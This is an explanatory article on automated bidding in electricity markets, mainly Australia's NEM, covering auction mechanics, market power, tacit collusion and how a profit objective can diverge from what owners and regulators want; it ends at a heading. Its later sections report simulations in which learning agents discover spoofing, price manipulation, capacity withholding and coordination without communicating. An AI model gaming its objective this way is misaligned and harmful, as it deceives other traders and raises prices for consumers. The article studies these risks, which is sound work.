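# Automated bidding in electricity markets: how bidding software can manipulate or coordinate prices, and how it is kept within limits

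## How electricity auctions and automated bidders work

Electricity is costly to store, and supply has to match demand at every moment. In many countries, a market operator balances the two by auction. Owners of power stations and batteries state how much they will supply and at what price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. An autobidder is software that sets or revises these bids with little or no human intervention. Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM), which serves the east and south-east of the country, runs such an auction every five minutes and publishes the bids the next day, which makes it a good market for studying autobidders.

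### A uniform-price auction

Suppose three sellers make offers for the same interval. A wind farm's owner offers 100 megawatts (MW) at $0 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a coal plant's owner offers 200 MW at $60, and a gas plant's owner offers 100 MW at $150. The operator sorts the offers into a merit order, from lowest to highest price, and accepts them in turn until it has met demand.

| Seller | Offer | Accepted when demand is 250 MW | Accepted when demand is 320 MW |
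|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 100 MW at $0 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Coal | 200 MW at $60 | 150 MW | 200 MW |
| Gas | 100 MW at $150 | none | 20 MW |
| Clearing price | | $60 | $150 |

The last bid needed to meet demand sets the clearing price, and every accepted seller receives it. The wind farm's owner bid $0 but receives, for the same output, $60 at the lower demand and $150 at the higher demand.

This rule gives a small seller a reason to bid honestly. A seller whose offer cannot change the price does best by offering at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour. A higher offer risks missing a profitable sale, and a lower one risks selling at a loss. This reasoning does not apply to a seller large enough to change the clearing price, because a higher offer then raises the income from everything else it sells.

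### Price bands, rebids and the five-minute clock

In the NEM, a seller divides each unit's capacity among up to ten price bands, and a battery has ten bands for discharging and another ten for charging. One bid covers a trading day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. and sets how many megawatts are offered in each band for each of the day's 288 five-minute intervals, according to Eschenbaum's *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026). A battery's owner might offer 40 MW at $90, 30 MW at $300 and 30 MW at $15,000. If the price clears at $120, only the first 40 MW run. The top band can be that high because the market price cap for 2025–26 was $20,300 per MWh, according to *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025) by the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which enforces the NEM's bidding rules.

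The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) sets out two deadlines for sellers in its *Spot Market Operations Timetable* (2025). The prices of the ten bands lock at 12:30 p.m. on the day before, but sellers can shift megawatts between bands until shortly before the interval begins. This is called rebidding, and it has much the same effect as changing the price. For example, if a seller moves 30 MW from the $15,000 band to the $90 band, capacity that would almost certainly have stood idle will probably run. *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025), by the consultancy Modo Energy, found that most late rebids by grid-scale batteries move capacity into lower bands so that the battery discharges.

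Sellers must give a brief, specific and verifiable reason for every rebid, along with the time of the event that prompted it. Only the final rebid for an interval before the deadline enters the dispatch calculation, according to the AER's (2026) consultation paper on its rebidding guideline. Earlier rebids may already have affected the price forecasts that AEMO recalculates every five minutes and that other sellers use.

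Until 1 October 2021, AEMO dispatched plant every five minutes but paid sellers a half-hourly price, averaged over six intervals. Since then, it has paid sellers the price for each five-minute interval, which favours equipment that can respond within minutes and software that can keep up with it. Battery owners also sell frequency control services in the same five-minute rounds. They are paid to hold capacity ready to correct small imbalances on the grid. They can't use that capacity to sell energy at the same time, so a bidder has to plan for both markets together.

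### When a power line is full

The example of three sellers assumed that power can flow freely from any seller to any buyer. Suppose instead that a line connects two regions, West and East. West has plenty of supply at $40. East needs 600 MW, and its only local plant burns gas at $120. If the line can carry 600 MW, West supplies everything and the price is about $40 in both regions. If the line can carry only 500 MW, the gas plant has to supply the last 100 MW, and the price in East rises to $120 while West stays at $40.

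The NEM has one price for each of its five regions. Some other markets, including California's and Texas's, have separate prices at many points on the network, so one full line can give two nearby sites different prices. In both designs, a full line shields sellers on the expensive side from distant competitors. According to the AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026), links between NEM regions restrain local market power only while they have spare capacity.

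The price gap also leaves AEMO with $40,000 an hour, because buyers in East pay $120 per MWh for 500 MW whose sellers in West receive $40. AEMO auctions the rights to these sums in advance, mostly to energy companies that want to insure themselves against price gaps. A generator's owner who holds such rights gains when the two prices separate, an incentive that nobody could see from the bids alone. The AER warns that this can weaken the incentive to generate in the more expensive region.

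### What stored energy costs

A coal plant's marginal cost is mostly fuel. A battery burns no fuel, and its owner has already paid to charge it when deciding whether to sell. The cost of selling a megawatt-hour now is therefore the money the owner could have made by selling it later.

Suppose a battery owner can sell energy at 5 p.m. for $120 per MWh. The forecast for 7 p.m. gives an 80 per cent chance of a $100 price and a 20 per cent chance of a $1,000 price, so energy kept until then is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = $280 per MWh on average. If the battery can't recharge cheaply in between, selling at $120 gives up an average of $160 per MWh, and an offer of about $280 just covers the owner's opportunity cost.

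Economists write the same reasoning as a recursion. Let *S* be the energy in store, *P* the current price and *q* the amount sold now (negative when charging). Leaving aside losses and wear, the value of the store at time *t* is

V<sub>t</sub>(S) = max over q of { P<sub>t</sub> · q + E[V<sub>t+1</sub>(S − q)] }

where E[…] is the average over possible futures. The battery's marginal cost is the amount by which that second term falls when the store is one megawatt-hour smaller. Eschenbaum estimates a richer version of this function for batteries in the NEM.

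This cost changes with every new forecast and every megawatt-hour discharged, which is the main innocent explanation for why batteries rebid so often. Two owners with the same battery but different forecasts can make very different offers, both in good faith. An outsider can at least compare a coal plant's offer with the price of coal. But when a battery's capacity is offered at $280 in a $120 market, the outsider cannot tell from the bid alone whether the owner expects a price spike or hopes to cause one.

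Forecasting errors can also be expensive. On the evening of 21 June 2026, the price in South Australia hit the $20,300 cap twice. Heynes (2026) reported in *Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time* that one battery, Mannum, took in an estimated AU$151,740, while another, Templers, lost AU$35,410 and was one of two charging at the cap. Sahand Karimi, the chief executive of the bidding-software company OptiGrid, which sells a rival product, told Heynes that charging at such a price often results from the battery's own bids. An owner who expects a later spike may bid to charge "at almost any cost", and if the spike arrives early, the battery buys at the spike price. Karimi also listed blameless causes, such as a battery still winding down from its previous instruction. But a charge bid with no sensible ceiling will cause this kind of loss sooner or later.

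### One bid, from forecast to dispatch

The vendor pdView describes its bidding product, pdBidr, in unusual detail in *Automated Bid Submission Processes*. Suppose a trader uses such software for a battery and offers 100 MW in its $300 band because the stored energy is worth about $280.

The trader has already chosen the ten band prices and submitted the first bid by hand before the 12:30 deadline. The software uses that bid as its reference. Early in the interval that starts at 10:00, AEMO publishes a new five-minute forecast, which triggers the calculation. The new forecast raises the value of stored energy to $450. The solver works out the most valuable schedule for the battery and translates it into megawatts per band. It cannot bid exactly $450 because the band prices were locked the day before, so it moves capacity to the next band that covers the new value, say $500. It may not be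 able to move all 100 MW, because in pdView's design the trader limits how much energy volume the software may reallocate. With a limit of 60 MW, the other 40 MW stay at $300. For frequency services, the software has no such reference and builds the allocation from scratch.

Before submitting a bid, the program checks that it differs from the one in force, that automatic submission is still switched on, and that no new manual bid has come in. It then submits the bid at a set time, for example 240 seconds into the interval. AEMO usually acknowledges it two to five seconds later, less than a minute before the next interval. AEMO then dispatches using the latest bids and publishes the price, and the cycle repeats.

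This sequence can fail because AEMO's interface accepts bids from several systems for the same unit. A trader's manual bid can arrive just before an automated bid based on outdated instructions, which then overrides it. To fix this, pdView checks again afterwards and resubmits the trader's bid as an error correction.

Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power argues in WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* that the battery owner "still holds the pen", because owners impose their own constraints and strategies on the software. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override what the software submits, since the calculation is too complex and too fast, but this is an inference from the difficulty of the task, without a count of actual overrides. The two views are reasonably compatible, since owners have a say through settings they choose in advance, such as charge limits, warranty conditions and appetite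 for risk, but very little say over individual bids.

### Fixed rules, optimisation and learning

The simplest autobidders follow fixed rules. A wind farm's software may offer all available output at a low price and revise the quantity when the wind forecast changes. Some batteries use rules that are almost as simple. Bonner (2026) reported in *Set it and forget it* that Gridmatic, a Californian company, studied 30 battery projects in California and found many operators bidding the same price and quantity every hour for long periods. Gridmatic attributes to this practice much of the gap between the median battery, which earned about US$2 per kilowatt per month, and the best, which earned more than US$6. The company sells battery optimisation, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

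Optimisation software works like the solver in the example. It forecasts prices, calculates the most profitable schedule within the battery's physical limits, submits a bid and repeats these steps when new data arrive. Battery owners in the NEM can buy Tesla's Autobidder, Fluence's Mosaic or one of several smaller products to do this. The price forecast may well come from machine learning, but an engineer specified the calculation that turns it into a bid. The label "AI-powered" doesn't show which part of a product learned from data, so anyone approving the product should ask.

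The remaining type of software learns its bidding strategy by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program observes a situation (the hour, stored energy, recent prices), tries a bid, and receives a score, typically the profit. Over many thousands of rounds, it shifts towards bids that have tended to lead to high total scores. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to bids. The designer defines the score but doesn't write the bidding rule, so even the designer may not know in advance what the rule will be.

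Fixed rules and optimisation are in everyday commercial use. There is less public evidence about the use of learned policies. The AER said in March 2026 that it knew of "some level of complex AI utilisation" in existing products and expected a significant increase, but it did not name the techniques. Vendors do not publish their code. Most of what researchers know about reinforcement-learning bidders, including the work on storage that Eschenbaum cites, comes from simulated markets, where early mistakes lose no real money.

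When researchers let several such programs bid against one another, they usually compare the outcome with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose two battery owners each choose a high or a low bid for one evening. If both bid high, each earns $50,000. If both bid low, each earns $30,000. If they differ, the low bidder earns $60,000 and the high bidder $20,000. Both bidding low is an equilibrium, because an owner who alone switched to high would earn $10,000 less. Both bidding high is not, because either owner could earn $10,000 more by switching to low. An equilibrium can therefore leave all the players worse off than some other outcome. It can also be uncompetitive, because large sellers can each find it best to bid above cost, whatever the others do. Learning programs do not always reach an equilibrium.

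### How common autobidders are, and who answers for what

The AER states in *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026) that autobidders now make the "vast majority" of rebids by renewable and battery resources in the NEM. The regulator gives no percentage, and its statement does not cover coal, gas or hydro. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim. The AER proposed in March 2026 that sellers tag automated rebids with a code, but it has since postponed the revision of its guideline.

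Sellers' rebids rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025, or about 200,000 a day in 2025, and the AER attributes the rise to automated bidding. Modo Energy reports far fewer, 5,000 a day in 2021 and 30,000 in 2025, but it counts only energy bids, and the AER notes that the increase has been especially sharp in frequency services. More batteries also mean more rebids, and installed battery capacity in the NEM grew from 2.2 to 6.1 gigawatts during 2025, according to ESD News' *Renewables easing wholesale electricity market pressure*. A few software companies serve much of this battery fleet.

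Four parties share the work. The owner, or whichever company has registered with AEMO to trade the plant's output, chooses the settings and is answerable for every bid, no matter whose software wrote it. The software provider supplies forecasts and builds the bids, and sometimes has its own trading desk, though some large owners do this forecasting and bidding in-house. AEMO accepts bids that are in the correct form, dispatches the plant, calculates the price and settles the payments. The AER monitors bidding and enforces the market's rules, which the Australian Energy Market Commission writes.

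## Telling market power from tacit collusion

An electricity price far above cost can have several causes. Supply may really be short. One seller may be large enough to raise the price profitably on its own, which economists call market power. Rivals may also keep prices high together, either by explicit agreement or, in tacit collusion, through repeated interaction without an agreement. These causes can produce the same price, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

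In a simple example, two sellers each have a marginal cost of €20 per MWh. Demand is 100 MW every hour at any price, and the market rules cap bids at €50 per MWh. Each seller offers all its capacity in a single bid, and if the two bids are equal, the sellers split the sales equally.

### Case A: either seller could supply everyone

Suppose each seller has 100 MW. If both bid €50, each sells 50 MW and earns 50 × (50 − 20) = €1,500 an hour. But either could bid €49.99, sell all 100 MW and earn almost €3,000. The rival would then sell nothing and would want to undercut in turn. If the sellers competed for only one hour, €20 would be the only stable price.

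They meet every hour, though. Suppose each bids €50 for as long as the other does, and bids €20 forever once the other undercuts. Undercutting then earns almost €3,000 once and nothing afterwards. Whether this is tempting depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value now of €1 of profit one period later. If δ is 0.9, a seller values €1 in an hour's time at 90 cents and €1 in two hours' time at 81 cents. Earning €1,500 every hour is therefore worth

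1,500 + 1,500δ + 1,500δ² + … = 1,500 / (1 − δ)

The high price lasts only if this sum is at least €3,000, so δ must be at least 0.5. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same threshold for two identical sellers and 1 − 1/n for n identical sellers. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by taking the whole market. The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.9 for ten.

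The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If the rival bids at cost for two hours and then returns to €50, an undercutter gains €1,500 now and loses €1,500 in each of the next two hours. Undercutting is then unprofitable if δ is above about 0.62. Learning software can also arrive at this punish-and-forgive pattern by trial and error.

Electricity sellers meet these thresholds easily. If interest is the only reason to prefer money now, δ = 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. At 10 per cent a year, δ for one hour is about 0.99999, and the formula implies that even a thousand identical sellers could keep the price at €50, which nobody expects. The formula leaves out how hard it is to notice that somebody has undercut, and to settle on a price and a division of sales without talking. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does little to explain how an industry reaches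 such an arrangement, or which one it reaches.

### Case B: the market needs both sellers

Now suppose each seller has only 60 MW. Both are pivotal suppliers, because demand of 100 MW exceeds what either can supply alone. Each is sure to sell 40 MW, even at the price cap.

Suppose one seller bids €40 and the other bids €50. The low bidder sells 60 MW and the high bidder sells the remaining 40 MW, both at €50. The low bidder earns €1,800 and the high bidder €1,200. Neither can gain by changing its own bid:

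| Change | Result | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bidder drops to €45 | Still sells 40 MW, now at €45 | €1,200 | €1,000 |
| High bidder drops to €39 | Sells 60 MW, but the price falls to €40 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Low bidder rises to €50 | Ties and sells 50 MW at €50 | €1,800 | €1,500 |
| Low bidder drops to €30 | Nothing changes | €1,800 | €1,800 |

If the low bid is below €40, undercutting it is even less attractive. These bids are a Nash equilibrium, and the price is €50 with no coordination. The sellers don't need memory, threats or concern for the future, so the result holds even if δ is zero. An optimiser with an accurate model of how its bids move the price can find the €50 bid in its first hour. The high bidder is withholding economically, because it leaves 20 MW idle that would cost €20 to run when the market price is €50.

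Market monitors look for such sellers with the residual supplier index. *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2023) defines it as the capacity available from all other sellers divided by demand. A value below 1 means that demand can't be met without the seller. Each seller's index is 1.0 in Case A and 0.6 in Case B.

The same sellers can move between the two cases within a day. In Case A, both become pivotal as soon as demand exceeds 100 MW, and an outage or a full power line can have the same effect. Identical €50 bids at 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. may therefore have different explanations. A seller has to predict when it will be pivotal to exploit those hours systematically. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that the power company RWE could predict when the market would need its plants.

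### Why a uniform price weakens the incentive to undercut

In Case B, the low bidder loses nothing by bidding low, because the other seller's bid sets the price for both. In *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, Fabra (2003) studied the effect of this when the same sellers bid against each other repeatedly. She compared uniform-price auctions with pay-as-bid auctions, in which each seller receives its own bid.

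Under pay-as-bid, a seller must bid €50 to be paid €50. If both sellers bid €50 in Case B, each sells 50 MW and earns €1,500, but either could bid a cent less, sell 60 MW and earn almost €1,800. Only the prospect of retaliation deters them, whereas under the uniform price neither had anything to gain from undercutting. Retaliation can push a seller's average profit down to €1,200, which it can always earn by selling 40 MW at the cap. The high price therefore lasts only if 1,500/(1 − δ) is at least 1,800 + 1,200δ/(1 − δ), which again requires a δ of at least 0.5.

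Repetition adds nothing in Case B because demand there does not depend on the price. Fabra assumed that customers buy less as the price rises, which she notes is the assumption least favourable to her conclusion. The high bidder then loses all of those sales, so it would prefer a somewhat lower price than the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. The best collusive scheme solves this by having the sellers take turns as the high bidder, who accepts a smaller profit because it will be the low bidder next time.

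Fabra concludes that collusion is at least as profitable under a uniform price as under pay-as-bid. It is more profitable when one seller cannot meet all demand and the sellers are too impatient to sustain the monopoly price under pay-as-bid. When either seller could meet all demand alone, as in Case A, collusion is equally profitable under both formats. Impatience is unlikely to matter much in practice, because δ is so close to 1 in hourly markets. The more useful lesson is probably that sellers have less cheating to detect and punish under a uniform price.

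Rotation is also hard to detect. Identical bids can reveal collusion under pay-as-bid, but under a uniform price, unequal bids and shifting market shares also occur without collusion. In *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions*, Dechenaux and Kovenock (2007) let sellers choose quantities as well as prices, and found that collusion may require them to withhold capacity. Brown and colleagues say that in many of these schemes, a seller offers most of its capacity at a low price and a small part at the collusive price. An ordinary bid with ten price bands can look the same. Brown and colleagues also note that a later paper by Benjamin disputes Fabra's result on rotation when demand is uncertain.

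### What helps and hinders coordination

Coordination is easier for electricity sellers because they bid against one another at least daily, sell an identical product, often know roughly what their rivals' plants cost to run, and compete with one another in several markets at once. Frequent bidding helps because it shortens the time an undercutter can profit before rivals respond. If rivals in Case A could respond only after 24 hours, the hourly δ would have to be at least 0.97 instead of 0.5.

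Unequal costs and capacities make it harder for firms to find terms that suit them all, and new entrants reduce the profits from collusion. Swings in demand also hinder collusion, because undercutting is most profitable when demand is high. In the model that Ivaldi and colleagues use, random swings in demand of 50 per cent above or below average raise the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.6.

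Poor information can be a more serious obstacle to collusion, because a seller who loses sales may not know whether a rival undercut it or demand fell. Rivals can cheat freely if the seller never retaliates, but retaliating every time would start price wars over harmless slumps. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if slumps wipe out sales in more than half of all periods, sellers cannot sustain the high price, however patient they are. Published bids remove this doubt. The NEM publishes bids the next day, which helps researchers and regulators but also lets sellers check on one another. Brown and colleagues describe the trade-off as unresolved, because more information tends to increase competition in models of a single auction.

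### Four causes and the evidence for each

Prices can also rise because of genuine scarcity. If demand in the example rises to 125 MW and the two sellers have 120 MW between them, there isn't enough electricity even if both bid €20 and run at full capacity. The price then has to rise until some customers stop buying, or the operator has to cut some off.

| Cause | In the example | Evidence that would support it | Remedies |
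|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Case A, after the sellers agree on €50 | Messages, meetings, shared plans | Prosecution and fines |
| Tacit collusion | Case A, with each seller expecting retaliation | Sellers pass up profits they could make alone; price cuts follow undercutting | Later publication of bids, new entrants, different auction rules |
| Unilateral market power | Case B | A pivotal seller; bids that are each seller's best reply; cheap capacity standing idle | New competitors, limits on pivotal sellers' bids, advance sales at fixed prices |
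| Genuine scarcity | Demand of 125 MW, capacity of 120 MW | All available plant runs, and reported outages are real | New capacity, more flexible demand |

Choosing the wrong remedy wastes effort. In Case B, a prosecutor would find no agreement, and delaying the publication of bids would change nothing. A third seller with 40 MW at the same cost would solve the problem, because neither original seller would be pivotal and a price of €20 would become stable.

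Investigators cannot distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by bids alone, since two managers who agree on €50 by telephone submit the same bids as two who settle on that price without speaking. The law treats the two kinds of collusion differently, so investigators look for communication, which can be hard to identify. In 2012, Italy fined three companies that had taken turns winning contracts to keep grid voltage stable. Brown and colleagues report that the companies seem to have communicated through published market data. The companies' bids in one week tracked those of two weeks earlier, and the operator published the data with a two-week delay.

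### Scarcity or withholding?

German authorities faced this question after November and December 2024, when a lack of wind and sun pushed day-ahead prices as high as €936 per MWh, compared with a yearly average of about €79. The energy regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, and the competition authority, Bundeskartellamt, describe their investigation in *Results of the investigation into price peaks in short-term electricity trading* (2025). The Bundeskartellamt checked whether the five largest producers had run the plants they reported as available, and whether their other plants had really been out of action.

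The five companies left an average of about 170 MW of available capacity idle during the peak on 6 November and 410 MW on 12 December. Most of it was storage or expensive, flexible plant whose owners focus more on same-day trading, where prices on 12 December were much lower. The Bundesnetzagentur estimated that the whole market left 4.5 and 3.4 GW unused in the most expensive hours. Neither authority found evidence of abuse, although the Bundesnetzagentur was still looking into some questions and the Bundeskartellamt acknowledged that it could not be certain about every reported outage.

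These checks are good at finding large-scale withholding, but they can't show that a price was competitive. If demand in Case B were 119 MW, the high bidder would sell 59 of its 60 MW. Only 1 MW would stand idle, but the price would be €50 instead of the €20 it would be if both sellers bid at cost. The German authorities found signs that some sellers had bid above marginal cost, but did not treat this as a breach in itself, partly because high prices in a shortage help to pay for power stations. However, *Understanding Competitive Pricing and Market Power in Wholesale Electricity Markets* calls it a myth that firms with large fixed costs must have market power to stay profitable. When supply is truly short, the price can exceed every plant's marginal cost even if everyone bids at cost.

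The heads of the two authorities drew different lessons from the same events. In the Bundesnetzagentur's announcement (2025), its president, Klaus Müller, called for new controllable capacity and more flexibility, which are remedies for scarcity. Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt, wanted the tenders for that capacity to reduce market concentration. Pasquini of Reuters later reported that Mundt had suggested capping how much one company could win. Germany may well need both more capacity and less concentration. For an earlier period, September 2021 to the end of 2022, ifo Institut's *Stromkonzerne nutzten ihre Marktmacht in Gaspreiskrise* (2026) attributes €10.7–20.5 billion of the largest producers' revenue to market power, on top of the effect of expensive gas.

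Prices spiked across Europe again on 3 December 2026. Harreman (2026), in *One sixth of the energy, 40% in the money*, blamed high gas prices and still, dark weather in central and eastern Europe. That may be right, but such weather also makes more sellers pivotal, so this explanation does not rule out market power.

### Unilateral or coordinated?

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), a paper on learning software, stresses that high profits alone don't distinguish market power from tacit collusion. Total profit is €3,000 an hour in both Case A and Case B. A better test is whether a seller could have earned more by changing only its own bid. In that hour, it could have earned almost €1,500 more in Case A but no more in Case B.

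Brown and Eckert (2019), in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, ran this check on three companies in Alberta, Canada. The market operator published all bids, without names, about ten minutes after each hour. Two of the companies, Capital Power and TransCanada, priced their bids in distinctive patterns that rivals could have used to identify them. Brown and Eckert held rivals' bids fixed and estimated what each company would have earned from different bids, allowing for uncertain demand and wind and for the cost of starting plants. Capital Power and TransCanada could both have earned more by acting alone. Capital Power gave up as much as 18.5 per cent of its average expected hourly profit on days when it used its pattern. The third company, ATCO, was already bidding in its own best interest.

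This supports the suspicion of coordination but doesn't prove it. Companies also miss profits by mistake, and contracts can change what is profitable. If the high bidder in Case B had already sold 40 MW at a fixed price, it would gain nothing by pushing the market price up to €50. An analyst who didn't know about the contract would misjudge the bidder's incentives.

The check can also miss coordination. In Case B, the low bidder earns €600 more than the high bidder, so each seller would rather bid low. If neither knows which role the other will take, there is an equilibrium in which both vary their bids at random and the price averages €44. They can raise the price to €50 by settling who bids high or by taking turns, and each bid remains the best reply to the other. Some economists still call this tacit collusion, but Brown and colleagues warn that a test of unilateral profit-seeking would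 not detect it.

Another clue is whether sellers' bids depend on what they expect to happen later. In Case A, a seller who expects the arrangement to collapse soon has a strong reason to undercut now, while in Case B such expectations don't affect bids. *Relational Collusion in the Colombian Electricity Market* (Bernasconi, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023) describes a real event that comes close to testing this. In January 2009, Colombia's regulator brought in an adviser who was known to think that publishing bids quickly helps sellers collude. Some sellers immediately cut their bids by 30 to 47 per cent, weeks before the regulator lengthened the publication delay from two days to 90. The most natural explanation is that their expectations had changed, since the information available to them had not.

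Bernasconi and colleagues had to infer which generating units belonged to the suspected cartel, and chose 14 fuel-burning units in one region. After the reform, staff involved in setting bids for these units stopped attending the industry association's technical meetings. The researchers think the sellers may have used the meetings to discuss bids, which would be explicit collusion, but they have no record of such a conversation.

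## Choosing what the software is told to maximise

An autobidder usually maximises profit, which is easy to measure but only partly reflects what the owner, the law and the power system require. The gap between what the software maximises and what people want is called objective misalignment. Because of it, the software can bid harmfully even if its code has no bugs and nobody intended harm.

### A typical objective

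Seredyński and Tsaousoglou score each simulated generator on the price times the quantity it sells, minus its production cost. A battery also needs a term for wear, because every cycle shortens its life. Leaving aside frequency services, its total profit is

Σ<sub>t</sub> (P<sub>t</sub> · q<sub>t</sub> − w · d<sub>t</sub>)

where P<sub>t</sub> is the clearing price in interval *t*, q<sub>t</sub> is the energy sold (negative when charging), d<sub>t</sub> is the energy discharged and *w* is the cost of wear per megawatt-hour discharged. Suppose a battery buys 100 MWh at $20, loses 15 MWh in storage and sells the other 85 MWh at $120. If wear costs $15 per MWh, the profit is 10,200 − 2,000 − 1,275 = $6,925.

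The formula leaves out much of what the owner cares about, such as the battery's warranty, output already sold at a fixed price, and the cost of being investigated. It also leaves out the law against market manipulation. The power system needs the battery to replace the most expensive plants, but the formula rewards a high price whatever its cause.

Suppose the battery has 100 MWh stored for the evening. If the software offers all of it, the price clears at $120 per MWh and the battery earns $12,000. If the software offers only 60 MWh, an expensive gas plant has to run, the price rises to $300, and the battery earns $18,000 with 40 MWh left over. The second bid, which is economic withholding, scores higher under the formula.

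Software will find that bid only if it accounts for its own effect on the price. In *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, Eschenbaum and Greber (2026) trained neural networks to manage batteries for people who trade solar power on a local platform. Some networks treated prices as given, while others accounted for their own influence on them. The second group held back energy in the evening, which raised the community's cost of trading with the outside grid by about 6 per cent. When the networks also received past clearing prices as inputs, the extra cost from market power more than doubled.

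Anyone approving an optimiser should ask whether it models how its own bids affect prices. This modelling has a legitimate use, because software that ignores the effect will overestimate what a large battery can earn. But the same model also lets the software identify when withholding capacity would be profitable.

### From profit to harmful conduct

Withholding already happens in the NEM. *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a 100 MW battery responded to a generator outage on 16 March 2023 by rebidding its capacity from the price floor to AU$10,000 per MWh, which set the price. The next day, after the price forecast changed, it rebid the capacity at AU$15,000. The AER found that these rebids had made high prices worse, but said that they might not have broken any rule.

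A profit maximiser can also exploit settlement payments. Market operators pay some sellers more than the clearing price, for example to compensate a plant that would otherwise run at a loss. If the software's score counts this compensation as income, bidding to obtain it can raise the score even when nobody needs the plant.

Bidding software could also lose money in one market to gain more in another. RenewEconomy's *Charge, Discharge, Dominate*, a commentary on the NEM, describes owners emptying a battery just before supply becomes tight. The battery then has nothing to sell when the price spikes, but the owner's gas or wind plants earn more. That gain would raise the software's score only if the score covered the owner's whole portfolio, not just the battery. Trading across markets is often harmless, though. In *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement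 Learning* (Paterakis, 2025), agents built to trade across two local markets earned more by doing so.

Rebids can also mislead other sellers through AEMO's price forecasts. Learning software might learn to submit a bid and later reverse it, because rivals' responses to the first version increase its earnings. It could learn this without any concept of deception, as long as its score rises when the pattern occurs.

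### The JPMorgan case

People exploited settlement payments long before learning software could. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes one case. A subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan Chase controlled the output of several old gas plants in southern California. The plants usually cost more to run than the market price, which averaged about US$30 to US$35 per MWh.

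California's grid operator, CAISO, guaranteed that any plant it scheduled would recover at least its bid price. From September 2010, JPMorgan combined its bid prices so that a plant looked cheap to CAISO's scheduling software but qualified for compensation at about twice the cost of running it at minimum output. On 22 September, one plant earned US$71,962 in the market and cost US$106,567 to run. CAISO then paid US$159,987 in compensation, leaving a profit of US$125,382. In October, JPMorgan staff projected profits of US$1.5–2.0 billion by 2018 if the strategy kept working for all the California plants.

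JPMorgan's traders went about this much as a learning program would. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the traders tested bids, studied the results and could usually predict how the market software would respond. One attempt in the Midwest lost US$139,000 in a day because the operator's system blocked the compensation. Another would have brought in about US$2.5 million for US$123,000 of gas, but an operator intervened manually.

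FERC counted 12 bidding strategies by JPMorgan, 10 of which began while its staff were already investigating. The two grid operators made four emergency rule changes in response. Closing one loophole did little to stop JPMorgan from looking for others, and an autobidder with the same objective could search much faster.

In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay a US$285 million penalty and return US$125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. According to CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), the operator's own market monitoring detected the bids.

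An autobidder scored on market revenue minus cost would have rejected the bids of 22 September, while one scored on total income, including compensation, would have repeated them. But compensation exists so that plants will run when the operator needs them, and an autobidder scored without it may turn down that work.

### Manipulation learned in simulations

Learning programs have discovered how to manipulate markets without being told to. The clearest experiments simulate financial markets. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) studied spoofing, the placing of orders that the trader intends to cancel, often to create a false impression of demand. It placed a learning program in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, including ten fast ones that predicted prices from the list of unfilled orders.

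Byrd's agent could buy, sell, bid slightly below the market price, cancel or refresh its orders, or wait. It was trained to maximise its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. After ten simulated days of training, it made most of its money from the fast traders, and its average daily profit reached about US$121,000 at the most profitable order size. A separate detector scored behaviour from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The agent averaged 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a strategy that Byrd had written to spoof and 0 for an honest one.

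The experiment made it easy for the agent to discover spoofing, because the agent had only six actions and some traders in the market were easy to fool. It still shows that an ordinary profit objective can be enough to lead an agent to spoof.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a trading agent that had to start and finish with no shares, so it could profit only by moving the price. Its only inputs were the time, its holdings and the current price. After 500 training rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last. In 1,000 new simulations, it made a statistically significant profit when price volatility was low or medium, but not when it was high. A conventional method that was given the market's equations, but had to estimate their parameters from 500 trades, lost money on average at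 every volatility level. With 5,000 trades, it beat the agent only at low volatility.

Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agent's strategy came from its scoring formula. The formula counted the value of shares bought as a gain, which pushed the agent towards buying first. When the researchers reversed the sign, it sold first. This makes the agent's discovery less impressive, but it also shows how much a single sign in the objective can change behaviour.

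*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations with several trading programs that learn and a group of investors who follow price trends. Programs that planned ahead pushed the price further than the news justified and then sold at the trend-followers' expense, while programs that only reacted to past results did not manipulate the price. The programs that planned ahead acted together without communicating. Goldstein considers such experiments a good guide to real markets because the programs cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. Even if they cannot, real trend-followers might change their behaviour after losing money.

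In electricity markets, something similar would require rivals that respond predictably to provisional bids or forecasts. Learning agents can also help the people who write market rules. *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2023) suggests using them in simulations to analyse manipulation and improve market design.

### When the expected fine is too small

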